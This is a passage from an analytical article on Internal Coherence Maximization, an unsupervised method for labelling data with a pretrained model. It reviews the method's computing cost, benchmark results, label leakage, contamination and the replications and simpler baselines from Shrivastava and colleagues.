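The choice of $K$ is a compromise. With $K = 0$, the model labels the first example without having seen any others, and Wen and colleagues found that its zero-shot accuracy was close to chance. Even random labels show the model what the task looks like and which words belong in the blank, but too many of them fill the prompt with errors that the search then has to correct. In preliminary experiments, the search often got stuck in a poor labelling when every example started with a random label or with the model's zero-shot prediction. Starting with eight random labels often worked well.

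The eight initial labels are random, so there is a 36% chance that more than half of them are wrong, though only a 1 in 256 chance that all of them are. If the search depended on a good start, its results would vary widely from run to run.

Wen and colleagues tested how the starting labels affect the search, using TruthfulQA and Meta's open 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They started the search with golden labels, random labels or entirely wrong labels, then put the labels it produced into a many-shot prompt and measured accuracy on test questions. Random labels gave about the same average accuracy as golden ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Entirely wrong labels led to a moderate drop. They attribute the limited effect of bad starting labels to the search's iterative design, which lets it return to those labels and correct them as it gathers better ones.

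Logic alone could not have produced the recovery from wrong labels, because it does not distinguish a correct labelling from a completely flipped one. What the model learned in pretraining presumably makes it resist false labels even when its prompt is full of them.

However, TruthfulQA is a favourable case. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule for this benchmark required two answers to the same question to have the same label if their true labels matched, and opposite labels otherwise. If the model is sure about one answer, the rule determines the labels of all the other answers to that question, including any that started out wrong. The search may recover less well from wrong labels on tasks without such a rule. Eight wrong labels are also a small part of a large dataset, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a search would fare after collecting a hundred.

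Another safeguard is to run the search several times from different random starts and keep the labelling with the highest score, as Mahbub and colleagues did. This protects against a run that gets stuck at a low score. It does not help when a wrong labelling scores higher than the correct one, and they had no labels that could reveal this. They used the same $\alpha$, temperatures and number of starting labels as Wen and colleagues. They found that one configuration worked well across their four datasets but warn that very different tasks may need new settings.

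### Computing cost

When Wen and colleagues labelled 128 examples, the search took an average of 2.0 iterations per example on Alpaca, 2.5 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on GSM8K. By comparison, a search that drew uniformly from just those 128 examples would need about 5.4 draws per example to draw each of them at least once. The extra weight for unlabelled examples with logical ties presumably accounts for much of the difference, although drawing from a larger pool would help too.

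The published pseudocode misleadingly uses $N$ for both the number of loop iterations and the number of examples. One iteration per example would not be enough to label them all, because the search would draw some examples more than once and reject some proposed labels.

Each iteration also takes more work as the search proceeds, because computing $U$ takes one forward pass (one run of the model on a prompt) for each labelled example. Shrivastava and colleagues estimate that a search labelling $n$ examples needs at least about $n/2$ forward passes per example, or $n^2/2$ in total, assuming one iteration per example. The rough totals below combine this minimum with Wen and colleagues' averages and leave out the repairs. The column for 256 examples assumes that the number of iterations per example stays the same.

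| Dataset | Iterations per example | Forward passes for 128 examples | Forward passes for 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 2.0 | 16,000 | 66,000 |
| TruthfulQA | 2.5 | 20,000 | 82,000 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 32,000 | 128,000 |

The search can use a small, roughly constant number of iterations per example even though its total computation grows with the square of the dataset's size. Repairs add more computation because the routine computes $U$ for every combination it considers.

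The prompts also get longer as the label set grows. Doubling the dataset roughly quadruples the number of forward passes and doubles the average number of examples in each prompt, so the amount of text the model processes grows about eightfold. Reusing computations for prompts that begin with the same examples can save some of this work. The forward passes needed to score a label set can run in parallel, but each iteration must finish before the next can start.

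Shrivastava and colleagues, who had trouble reproducing the published results with the official code, said the search needed a prohibitive amount of computation. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama took them hours on four H200s, which are high-end Nvidia chips for AI. A simpler method, which uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next, labelled 1,000 examples from the same dataset in about 40 minutes. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

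Other users of ICM also found that it takes a lot of computation. Mahbub and colleagues report four to six hours for a single search. For their survey questions from 13 countries, they ran a separate search for each country on each of four splits of the data, or 52 searches in all. At the reported speed, that is more than 200 hours, not counting any repeats from different random starts. Alizadeh and colleagues cut their dataset from about 1.7 million moral judgments to 2,024 because ICM is so computationally intensive.

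Wen and colleagues probably labelled their training sets of 2,048 to 2,560 examples in batches. A single search over 2,560 examples would take millions of forward passes, and the prompt could not hold all the labels, since only 160 Alpaca examples fitted into it. Shrivastava and colleagues mention a batch of 256 when they describe their attempt with the official code, and ten batches of that size make exactly 2,560. Ten separate searches would together need a tenth of the forward passes of one large search. But the score would then measure mutual predictability only within each batch, so it would not prevent the labels in different batches from following different concepts. Even 256 Alpaca examples would not fit into the prompt, so the software may also show the model only some of the labelled examples at a time.

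Long inputs make the limit on prompt length much more restrictive. Wen and colleagues list this problem in their blog post as one of the method's two main limitations. A single example from the data used to train a commercial assistant can run to thousands of tokens, which leaves room for few others in the prompt. For such data, they use a version of ICM that fine-tunes the model on the other labels instead of putting them in the prompt.

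## Results on truthfulness, math checking, helpfulness and author gender

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks whose inputs are short enough for the ordinary search. Three use public benchmarks, which are TruthfulQA for truthfulness, GSM8K for math and Alpaca for helpfulness. In the fourth, the model guesses which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task that people do badly. On the tasks with golden training labels, models that learned from ICM's labels scored within about one point of models that learned from the golden ones. Alpaca's only training labels came from crowdworkers, and the model that learned from ICM's labels scored 2.5 points higher than the one that learned from theirs.

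### What the model has to judge

In one TruthfulQA item, the question is which cities get less rainfall than Boston, and the claim is that San Francisco and Los Angeles do. The model has to judge whether the claim is true, which it is. The golden labels come from the benchmark. The team used 2,560 claims for training and 1,000 for testing.

GSM8K is normally used to test whether a model can solve math problems, but Wen and colleagues used it to test whether a model can tell if a proposed solution is correct. In one item, Arnel has ten boxes of pencils, and the proposed solution says that he shared 5 × 8 = 40 pencils with friends, so there were 10 + 40 = 50 pencils in all and 5 in each box. To get golden labels, the team checked the final answer and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, compare the intermediate steps with the benchmark's own solution, so some labels may be wrong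 because of Claude's mistakes. There were 2,560 solutions for training and 2,971 for testing. The model labels each solution with a single token, without writing out any reasoning, so its accuracy does not measure how well it could solve the problems itself.

In one Alpaca comparison, the user asks for a medium-level sudoku puzzle. Response A claims to have attached one, and response B starts by describing the 9 × 9 grid and how to fill it in. People could reasonably disagree about which response is more helpful and harmless. The team trained on 2,048 comparisons and tested on 933, using majority votes as the golden test labels.

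The team used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other tasks. They trained all the weights of the smaller model and used LoRA for the larger one, which takes less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

### Accuracy on the test questions

The table gives test accuracy in percent. Guessing would score about 50.

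| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Alpaca | Author gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt, no training | 60 | 48 | 50 | about 65 |
| CCS probe | 63.0 | 67.0 | 53.0 | – |
| Trained on human labels | – | – | 65.5 | – |
| Trained on GPT-4o's labels | 81.9 | 75.1 | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| Trained on ICM's labels | 90.9 | 77.0 | 68.0 | 79.7 |
| Trained on golden labels | 92.0 | 78.1 | – | 80.5 |

According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the ICM result in the gender column came from many-shot prompting, not fine-tuning. The zero-shot figure in that column is their approximate reading of the original result.

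ICM scored 1.1 points below golden labels on both TruthfulQA (11 of 1,000 claims) and GSM8K (about 33 of 2,971 solutions). Sampling error on tests of this size is a little under one point, so the differences could easily be due to chance, and it is fair to say that ICM matched golden labels. It closed about 97% of the gap between zero-shot and golden-label performance on TruthfulQA and about 96% on GSM8K.

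The TruthfulQA result is less impressive than it looks, because the consistency rule for that benchmark used the true labels. The GSM8K result does not have this problem.

The golden-label scores are also a ceiling only for training sets of this size. GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many labelled examples as the experiments used. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained on all of them, accuracy with golden labels rose by about 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods they tested gained much less or collapsed. This is plausibly because 2,500 labels mostly bring out abilities the model already has, while 30,000 also add new ones. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at that scale.

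Wen and colleagues say in the original abstract that ICM matches golden supervision on all three benchmarks. That is too strong for Alpaca, which had no golden training labels to compare with. These experiments don't show how well the model would have done after training on majority votes.

### How strong the baselines were

The zero-shot baseline used a prompt that Anthropic had optimized to make a pretrained model behave like an assistant, but its accuracy was still at chance on GSM8K and Alpaca. Zero-shot accuracy is sensitive to small prompt details, so the team's format may have lowered it somewhat.

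Wen and colleagues gave CCS two advantages that require labels. They trained probes on different layers of the model and reported the best layer for each benchmark. As in the original CCS experiments, they also kept the better of the probe's two readings. CCS still scored 10 points lower than ICM on GSM8K, 15 lower on Alpaca and 28 lower on TruthfulQA.

For the GPT-4o baseline, the team had GPT-4o label each training example ten times and fine-tuned Llama on the majority labels. GPT-4o had been heavily post-trained with human feedback, and Wen and colleagues say it also had an unfair advantage in size. Llama still scored higher on every task when fine-tuned on its own ICM labels. The margin was between 1.9 and 2.8 points on three tasks. It was 9 points on TruthfulQA, but there ICM used a consistency rule built from the true labels, which GPT-4o did not have.

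On Alpaca, GPT-4o's labels and the crowdworkers' labels led to almost the same accuracy (65.2% and 65.5%). Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used in GPT-4o's post-training may limit its ability to judge helpfulness. The similar accuracies are weak evidence for this, because two sources of labels can be about equally accurate and still make quite different mistakes.

ICM also beat Meta's chat version of Llama by a large margin, although the paper plots those scores without stating them in the text. Wen and colleagues argue that developers have probably already optimized their chat models for tasks like these because the benchmarks are popular. In their blog post, however, they note that to their knowledge Meta did not train the chat model directly on the tasks in the experiment. The comparison is uneven in any case, because the ICM model had trained on more than two thousand examples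 in exactly the format of the test, whereas the chat model was prompted zero-shot in a format new to it. A fairer reading is that training on a specific task, even without human labels, improves performance on that task more than general post-training does.

### What it means to beat human labels

Each human training label on Alpaca is one crowdworker's opinion, while each golden test label is the majority vote of four people. So a model trained on ICM's labels predicted a small group's majority vote better than a model trained on single opinions did. The comparison didn't include training labels from careful experts, or from several people voting on each example.

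The single opinions probably come from the dataset that Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) collected for *AlpacaFarm* to study how models learn from human feedback. They gave a 25-question qualification test to 34 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' choices more than 70% of the time. Those workers compared pairs of responses to 10,000 instructions and were paid a median of $21 an hour, about $3,000 in total. The pay was reasonable, but the 70% bar for agreement was not very high.

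They also disagreed with one another a lot. The documentation of *AlpacaEval*, a tool for ranking chat models, reports on about 650 comparisons that four crowdworkers each judged. The test votes in the ICM experiments may come from the same collection, although the number of comparisons (933) does not match. The documentation gives the following rates of agreement with the human majority:

| Judge | Agreement with the majority |
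|---|---|
| Best GPT-4 prompt | 69.2% |
| One of the crowdworkers | 65.7% |
| A rule that always picks the longer response | 62.2% |

If the ICM test resembled this one, a model trained on human labels (65.5%) did about as well as a single crowdworker, and ICM (68.0%) did slightly better. Both were only a few points ahead of a rule based only on length. According to *AlpacaEval*, crowdworkers also often favour style over factual accuracy. A higher Alpaca score may therefore partly reflect a closer match to crowdworkers' tastes, including ones that have little to do with helpfulness.

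Disagreement among the annotators also limits the score that any model can reach. Suppose every annotator picks the better response 74% of the time, independently of the others. One annotator would then agree with the majority of three others about 66% of the time, which fits the table. But even a perfect judge would score only about 83%, because the majority would be wrong on the remaining pairs. The limit could be much lower. If annotators all agreed on a third of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, nobody could expect to score more than about 67%. ICM's 68.0% could be near the best possible result or well short of it.

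The 2.5-point margin is modest, about 23 of the 933 test comparisons. The results varied by less than a point between runs, but all the runs used the same test set, and the sampling error of each score is about 1.5 points. ICM probably beats the crowdworkers' labels on this task, but its lead could be considerably smaller on a different set of test questions.

### A task that people do badly

Wen and colleagues also tested ICM in the situation that motivated it, where the model has a skill that its human supervisors lack. None of the three benchmarks covers this. They used the Blog Authorship Corpus, an academic dataset of blog posts with information that the bloggers gave about themselves. They paired a post by a man with a post by a woman and asked which one a man was more likely to have written. They wanted to find out how much of this ability a pretrained model already has, not to improve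 it. The task is suitable because the experimenters can look up the correct answer, even though people reading the posts usually can't tell.

To measure how well people do, the team hired five annotators through the freelancing site Upwork, all native speakers with extensive experience in reading and writing. Each annotator read every pair and picked the post that seemed more likely to be by a man. Their labels were 60% accurate on 100 test pairs and 53.8% accurate on the 48 training pairs, which the team wanted to use as examples in a prompt.

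The 53.8% figure is probably the accuracy of individual labels rather than of a majority vote. Five labels for each of 48 pairs make 240, and 129 correct ones would give 53.75%, while the closest possible scores for a majority vote on 48 pairs are 52.1% and 54.2%. If the 60% on the test pairs is also an average over individuals, a majority vote among the five could have been more accurate, up to about 68% if their mistakes were independent. That would still be far below the 79.7% that the model reached with ICM's labels, or the 80.5% with golden ones. The small sample doesn't explain the gap either, since the plausible range for human accuracy with 100 pairs is about 50% to 70%.

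When prompted with the human-labelled examples, the model performed well below its ability, as one would expect from labels that are barely better than coin flips. Shrivastava and colleagues found that on this task a few examples with random labels made the model much less accurate than it was with no examples.

The experiment is good evidence that weak human supervision can hide a model's skill, but weaker evidence that ICM is needed to bring it out. When Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the task, the pretrained model scored about 75% with a zero-shot prompt, 10 points more than in the original experiment, and about 78% with many golden examples in the prompt, 2 points less than in the original. They don't know why the results differ, but suspect that the prompt format accounts for some of the difference. By their numbers, the pretrained model with a zero-shot prompt was already far better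 than the annotators, which left only about 3 points for any elicitation method to gain.

Detecting an author's gender is also a particular kind of superhuman skill. It depends on many small regularities in word choice and subject matter, which a model learns by reading far more text than any person could. Finding a subtle flaw in a long program or proof takes a chain of reasoning, and a model may not draw on that ability in the same way when it gives a single-token verdict.

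### Larger and newer models

Wen and colleagues found that on TruthfulQA, ICM fell moderately short of golden labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but did about as well with the 70-billion-parameter one. They conclude that ICM improves as pretrained models become more capable.

Two models and one benchmark are not enough to establish a trend, and the GSM8K result is some evidence against one, because the small model nearly matched golden labels there. Perhaps model size matters less than how well the model has learned the subject. An 8-billion-parameter model can follow grade-school arithmetic, but it has learned fewer of the facts needed to recognize a popular misconception.

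OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and Meta released Llama 3.1 that July, so both were about a year old when the ICM paper first came out and are well over two years old as of December 2026. Today's leading models are far more capable, and grade-school math is no longer a serious test for them. Beating GPT-4o's labels therefore doesn't imply that ICM would beat labels from a current chat model. But ICM might also do better with newer models, since a stronger pretrained model has more to elicit. Researchers have been slow to test this. A follow-up that Anthropic published in March 2026 moved to harder datasets but still used the same two Llama models.

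### Leaked labels and memorized benchmarks

Wen and colleagues write that they were initially very skeptical of their results because the accuracy was suspiciously close to that of training on real labels. A bug that exposed the correct labels to the algorithm could have produced the same pattern. They therefore reran the experiment several times on different datasets, and also ran the algorithm on a new file that contained the data without labels. One coauthor independently replicated the findings with different code and a different model, the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

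These checks make a simple bug unlikely. The method's failure to find the preference for poems about the sun also counts against a bug, since leaked labels would have raised accuracy there too. However, deleting the labels from a file does not prevent a leak if the file still records which TruthfulQA answers share a true label.

Shrivastava and colleagues got worse results when they ran the official code with settings that the original team confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell sharply to about 46% before the search finished a batch of 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and gradually fell to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. The accuracies in the paper are still believable, because much simpler unsupervised methods come close to them on the same datasets, but it isn't clear that the published code produces them reliably.

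Contamination is harder to rule out, because TruthfulQA and GSM8K had been public since 2021 and Llama may have been trained on their questions and answers. ICM would then be eliciting memorized answers rather than an ability to judge claims. Golden-label training would benefit from the same memorization, so the comparison between the two would remain fair, but the results would be weaker evidence that ICM can label new questions whose answers are not in the training data.

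Wen and colleagues could not inspect Meta's training data for Llama, but they offer four reasons not to worry too much that the model had memorized the benchmark answers. The first is that zero-shot accuracy was close to chance. This is weak evidence, because the same prompts also failed to elicit knowledge the model plainly had, so they could easily have failed to elicit memorized answers too. The second is that they converted GSM8K and TruthfulQA into true-or-false tasks, which would prevent the model from reciting a memorized passage. But a model that had memorized the answer to a GSM8K problem, such as 5 pencils in each of Arnel's boxes, could still use it to reject a solution that gives 7.

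They also cite evidence about Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Training Qwen models with random rewards improved their benchmark scores, which suggests that the models had seen the benchmarks before. The same training did not improve Llama's scores. This is more reassuring, but it is evidence about how the two families respond to one kind of training and does not show that Llama's data was free of these questions.

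Their last reason is that ICM also worked on private data from Anthropic's production of chat assistants, which was not in the model's pretraining data. Of the four reasons, this is the strongest evidence for the method in general, but it can't rule out that the pretraining data included the public benchmarks.

How much contamination matters depends on the task. Language models wrote the proposed GSM8K solutions, so Llama could not have memorized whether each one was correct, though it may have known the final answers. Alpaca's labels record which response a few crowdworkers preferred, and a model seems unlikely to remember thousands of such preferences. TruthfulQA is the most exposed because its questions and answers are fixed. Memorization is also hardest to distinguish from knowledge on this benchmark, because a model could have learned many of the correct answers from web pages that debunk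 the same misconceptions, without seeing the benchmark itself.

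## Which parts of the method do the work

ICM combines several techniques, each of which could improve a model's labels. The prompt shows the model examples of the task, the model's earlier answers help it label new questions, a program removes contradictions, and labels score higher when they predict one another, a property called mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to mutual predictability, but Shrivastava and colleagues came close to ICM's reported accuracy with methods that never compute it. The dispute matters in practice because scoring mutual predictability makes the compute needed for the search grow with the square of the number of examples.

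### The evidence for mutual predictability

Wen and colleagues also ran ICM without logical consistency. On TruthfulQA, the results were only moderately worse, because the search rarely collapsed into giving every claim the same label. On Alpaca, the search almost always collapsed this way. Removing consistency often left the best results as good as before, but made results more variable because more runs collapsed. The team concludes that mutual predictability is the main source of ICM's accuracy.

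That conclusion fits TruthfulQA better than Alpaca, where the method almost always fails without consistency. The paper also has no run that keeps consistency but drops mutual predictability. Such a run would set $\alpha$ to zero, so the score would count only contradictions. The search would still draw an example, show the model the other labels, take the model's best guess and repair any contradiction (perhaps using the model's confidence to choose between repairs). If the repairs succeeded, the score would be zero before and after, so the search would accept every label. This would amount to bootstrapping with a consistency check, one example at a time, and Shrivastava and colleagues tested something very similar.

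Wen and colleagues also tested whether any labels about as accurate as ICM's would work equally well, since Llama might simply tolerate some errors on these benchmarks. They made sets of randomly perturbed labels with the same accuracy as ICM's. For example, if ICM gets 85 of 100 labels right, flipping 15 of the golden labels at random gives a set with matching accuracy. They put each set into many-shot prompts and measured accuracy on test questions. ICM's labels always did substantially better. The team suspects that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of what a correct label is.

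That is plausible because ICM's mistakes probably fall mostly on claims that the model finds hard, where a wrong label does little to obscure the concept. A random flip can label a claim such as "2 + 2 = 5" as True, and including that example in the prompt makes the task much less clear.

But the control does not isolate the effect of mutual predictability. Any method that relies on the model's own predictions would tend to make its mistakes on hard claims. Random flips can also break the logical rules. If the team flipped labels independently, an error rate of 15% would leave about a quarter of Alpaca's reversed pairs with both labels True or both False. Some of the advantage of ICM's labels might therefore come from their logical consistency. A better control would compare ICM's labels with equally accurate labels from bootstrapping.

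A third comparison is with CCS, which relies on consistency between a statement and its negation and scored 10 to 28 points below ICM. Wen and colleagues argue that many prominent features other than truth can satisfy simple logical rules, and that mutual predictability addresses this weakness. However, CCS trains a small probe on activations while ICM fine-tunes the whole model, so the objective is only one of many differences between them. A probe with an objective modelled on mutual predictability did no better than CCS.

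### Five ingredients

Shrivastava and colleagues list five ingredients of ICM that could explain its results:

- **Examples with random labels:** ICM starts with a few of these, and they may show the model what the task looks like.
- **Bootstrapping:** the model's predictions become examples in later prompts, so better labels may lead to better predictions.
- **Confident predictions first:** the search may label easy questions early and use them to label harder ones.
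- **Logical consistency:** the rules exclude many wrong labellings.
- **Mutual predictability:** the search favours labels that the model can predict from all the others.

They built simple methods from the first four ingredients, without computing mutual predictability. They used the same datasets and Llama models as Wen and colleagues, with similar settings.

They used the labels from each method for prompting and fine-tuning. For prompting, they put labelled training examples before each test question. For fine-tuning, they labelled 512 training examples, trained the model on them, had the updated model label another 512, and continued for three passes through the training set. They then tested the fine-tuned model zero-shot. For both uses, they report how much of the gap between the untrained zero-shot model and the same procedure with golden labels was recovered.

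### Random labels in the prompt

The crudest method picks training examples at random, labels half of them True and half False regardless of their content, and puts them in the prompt. With only two examples, it recovered 53% to 93% of the prompting gap, depending on the dataset.

On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within one point of few-shot prompting with golden labels. On TruthfulQA, four examples with random labels added about 13 points to zero-shot accuracy. On GSM8K, four examples with random labels added about 10 points and reached about 61%, the highest accuracy with random labels. Golden labels reached about 68% with 16 examples. Zero-shot accuracy on GSM8K must therefore have been about 51%, so random labels closed about 10 points of the 17-point gap between zero-shot prompting and golden labels.

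Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, so the examples must help by showing the format, the two possible answers and the kind of claim the model has to judge. Much of the gap between zero-shot prompting and golden labels on these benchmarks therefore does not depend on label quality. ICM also puts examples in the prompt, so it would get this part of the improvement even if its search did nothing useful.

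For fine-tuning, the method recovered 62% to 96% of the gap. The random labels appeared only in the prompt the model used to label the training examples. The model then trained on its own predictions.

The author-gender task was an exception because random labels made the model less accurate. But a single round of bootstrapping was enough to match few-shot prompting with golden labels.

### Enforcing consistency

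Enforcing consistency can raise accuracy a lot when a model favours one answer regardless of the content. Suppose it gives "A is better than B" a truth score of 2.0 and "B is better than A" a score of 1.2. Both scores are positive, so it labels both claims True and gets one right. If it did this for every pair, its accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing, even if the better response always had the higher score. Labelling only the higher-scoring claim in each pair True, as Shrivastava and colleagues did, would then raise accuracy to 100% without any new information.

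For each GSM8K problem, their program finds the solution with the highest truth score. If that score is positive, the program labels this solution and all others with the same final answer True, and the rest False. Otherwise, it labels all the solutions False.

Fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions corrected in this way almost matched golden labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA. The method used no search and no examples in the labelling prompts. It still involved a form of bootstrapping, because the model labelled each new batch after training on the earlier ones. When the team generated all the labels at the start, results on small training sets were significantly worse.

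The team could enforce consistency on the training data but not on the test questions, because a user who wants to check one solution may have no others to compare it with. Also, every problem in the GSM8K test set comes with exactly one right and one wrong solution, so a rule that compared them would make the task much easier.

### Bootstrapping

The bootstrapping method has three steps:

1. The model labels a random subset of the training examples zero-shot.
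2. A program puts eight of these predictions in the prompt, four True and four False, and the model labels another random subset.
3. The new predictions serve as examples in a longer prompt. For the prompting results, 128 of them precede each test question. For fine-tuning, 32 of them help the model label the examples that it will train on.

On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to that of golden examples. On GSM8K, accuracy improved little with fewer than two rounds. On Alpaca, random labels already worked about as well as golden ones, so bootstrapping could add little. Further rounds or a longer final prompt added at most one or two points to prompting accuracy and nothing to fine-tuning accuracy.

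The even split between True and False in the prompts also helps prevent the model from giving every example the same label, which is the purpose of ICM's penalty for contradictions. An even split is reasonable here because the datasets are roughly balanced, but on a task without labels, nobody would know whether the data was balanced.

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested whether it helps to start with easy questions. From each batch of 512 predictions, they kept only the 64 most confident Trues and the 64 most confident Falses as examples for the next round. This improved results on TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference on GSM8K and Alpaca, where confident predictions were only slightly more accurate than the rest. After more rounds, this selection was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping. ICM's acceptance rule, which strongly favours confident labels if the software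 follows the published formula, may therefore contribute less than it seems.

The best simple method, which enforces consistency after every round of bootstrapping, recovered 83% to 100% of the prompting gap and 91% to 99% of the fine-tuning gap. Small differences within these ranges mean little. On GSM8K, for example, the few-shot prompting gap was 17 points, so one point of accuracy is 6% of it. For Alpaca, the "golden" training labels are presumably the crowdworkers' single opinions, since Wen and colleagues had no better ones. Closing the gap on Alpaca would then only mean matching those crowdworkers, whom ICM reportedly beat by 2.5 points.

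Fabien Roger, who worked on both studies, initially wrote that something about combining consistency with mutual predictability worked very well, although he did not know why. The follow-up experiments, run by researchers he was mentoring, made him more skeptical that mutual predictability was essential. Another researcher who was replicating ICM also thought that consistency mattered much more. Roger's change of mind is not separate evidence, since it rests on the follow-up experiments.

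### A stray space in the prompts

The comparison between ICM and the simple methods was not entirely fair. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the prompts in the ICM code ended with a space, a flaw they removed from their own prompts.

A space at the end of the prompt matters because Llama's tokenizer usually stores a word together with the space before it. After "The capital of France is", the natural next token is " Paris", with its space. If the prompt already ends with a space, the next token would have to be "Paris" without one, a sequence that is rare in the training text. Numbers are the main exception, so the model tends to predict a number. In the team's example, it continued with a distance from Spain in kilometres. On the benchmark tasks, most of the likely next tokens were also numbers, and the model still gave " True" and " False", which add a second space, higher probability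 than "True" and "False".

Removing the space from the prompts improved zero-shot accuracy a little and accuracy with random labels more, so ICM's published lead over zero-shot prompting is probably slightly too large. But the flaw also puts ICM at a disadvantage against the simple methods, because ICM's figures come from the original paper, which used the flawed prompts. Part of the simple methods' strong results may therefore come from better formatting. Shrivastava and colleagues wanted to rerun ICM with better prompts but could not get the official code to work well enough.

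### How the TruthfulQA rule leaks the answers

Wen and colleagues write that their consistency rule for TruthfulQA was that two different answers to a question cannot both be true. Many TruthfulQA questions have several correct answers, so this rule would be a poor one if taken literally. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule used in the experiments instead required two answers to have the same label if and only if their golden labels matched.

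One benchmark question is about the biggest city in Europe that does not host a national government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and the benchmark labels all four False. London, Rome and Moscow are easy to reject because they are capitals. Saint Petersburg is much harder to reject because it is very large and not a capital. (The benchmark presumably counts Istanbul, which is larger, as European.) A model might well label Saint Petersburg True and the others False, which would satisfy the rule in the paper.

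The rule based on golden labels requires all four answers to be True or all four to be False, so if the model labels London False, it must also label Saint Petersburg False. The rule allows only two of the 16 possible labellings for four answers, and two of 1,024 for ten.

The leak can also affect mutual predictability. Four cities cannot all be the biggest, so a prompt that labels all four answers True is contradictory, and the model may give those labels lower probabilities. The all-False labelling would then score higher than the all-True one even if the model had learned nothing about the cities.

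Shrivastava and colleagues used the same rule to make their results comparable, and they warn in a footnote that leakage may have helped both ICM and their own consistent methods on TruthfulQA, so neither result on this benchmark is clean evidence for unsupervised labelling. But the leak can't fully explain the results. When Wen and colleagues removed consistency, which also removed the leak, the results were only moderately worse. Random labels and ordinary bootstrapping don't use the rule either, and both improved on zero-shot accuracy.

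### Labels that got worse during the search

When Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM with the official code, label accuracy fell from a peak of about 75% to 46% on Alpaca, and from about 65% to 60% on the author-gender task. Even on a full batch of 256 balanced labels, random guessing could easily score 46%, so the final Alpaca labels were useless. The search may have drifted towards giving every example the same label, or towards a concept unrelated to helpfulness, but we can't tell which from the accuracy alone. The 75% peak may be somewhat inflated, because there were fewer labels at that point and their accuracy was more subject to chance.

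One remedy is to stop the search at the peak, but finding the peak requires correct labels, and ICM is meant for tasks that have no reliable ones. In ordinary training, developers routinely set aside some labelled examples and stop when accuracy on them begins to fall. If an experimenter did this with ICM, the labels would be a form of supervision, and the resulting accuracy would no longer show what the method can do without it. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore thought it would be unfair to report only the peak accuracy, especially since the period of high accuracy was short.

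ICM's own score, $U$, is a poor guide to when to stop the search. $U$ tends to fall as the search adds labels, whether or not they are correct, and the search accepts every change that raises $U$, even one that makes the labels less accurate. Changes in $U$ may therefore not match changes in accuracy.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* reports a similar rise and fall for a related method that repeatedly resamples a model's answers, using its other answers as examples. The experimenters tested a small chat model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on sets of 100 GSM8K problems. With the best setting, accuracy averaged 24.9% at the start, 45.9% in each run's best round, and 35.6% after 40 rounds. They suspect that too much optimization can lead the method to settle on highly coherent but less accurate answers, and they recommend stopping early, among other remedies.

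One could choose the stopping point on a similar task that has labels, then use it on the unlabelled task. This would be fair if the peak came at about the same time in every run. In these experiments the peak came at round 20 on average, but the reported standard error of 1.6 rounds over 100 runs implies a standard deviation of about 16 rounds, so the peaks were spread over most of the 40 rounds. Stopping every run at round 20 would stop many of them far from their peaks. The average of 45.9% is also optimistic, because the experimenters used the correct answers to find each run's best round.

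### Larger training sets

The simple methods nearly matched golden labels only on small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy rose about 10 points with golden labels, but it rose less with the simple methods, and in most cases not at all. Some of the simple methods fell to 50% to 55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

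The collapse came from repeatedly training the model on its own new labels. A mistake it learns from one batch can affect its labels for the next, and a larger dataset gives mistakes more chances to build up. Generating all the labels once, before training, prevented the collapse. But for bootstrapping and for random labels with consistency, the larger training set was still no better than the small one.

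If golden labels keep helping on larger datasets because they teach the model something new, the model's own labels can't replace them. Adding more unsupervised labels also doesn't correct systematic mistakes, since the model is likely to make the same mistakes on the new examples.

The same limit may apply to ICM, but Shrivastava and colleagues did not test it on the larger datasets. The closest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who trained reward models on ICM's labels for pairs of responses. Increasing the training data from 512 pairs to 5,000 raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 63% to 69% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 74% to 79% with Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM can therefore benefit from more data up to 5,000 pairs, but that is far fewer than 30,000 examples.

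### What is left for mutual predictability

The follow-up experiments are good evidence that a method doesn't need to compute mutual predictability to do well on these benchmarks with a few thousand examples. Mutual predictability may still matter, because bootstrapping may increase it without computing it. In each round, the model sees some existing labels and chooses the label that best fits them. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that labels chosen this way will often be easier to predict from one another.

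*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* makes this connection more precise with a close relative of mutual predictability called coherence. To compute coherence, the model goes through the examples in order and predicts each label only from the earlier ones, rather than from all the others as in mutual predictability. A simple form of bootstrapping also goes through the examples in order, but draws each label at random according to the model's probabilities. It is more likely to produce a highly coherent set of labels than an incoherent one, because the probability of drawing a set is the product of the same probabilities that determine its coherence.

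The method that Shrivastava and colleagues tested is only loosely related to this, because it takes the more probable label instead of drawing one at random, and its prompts contain only a selection of the earlier predictions. The theoretical result is also less useful for methods that strongly favour the most coherent labels. The result makes the indirect explanation plausible, but it doesn't show how much of bootstrapping's accuracy comes from mutual predictability.

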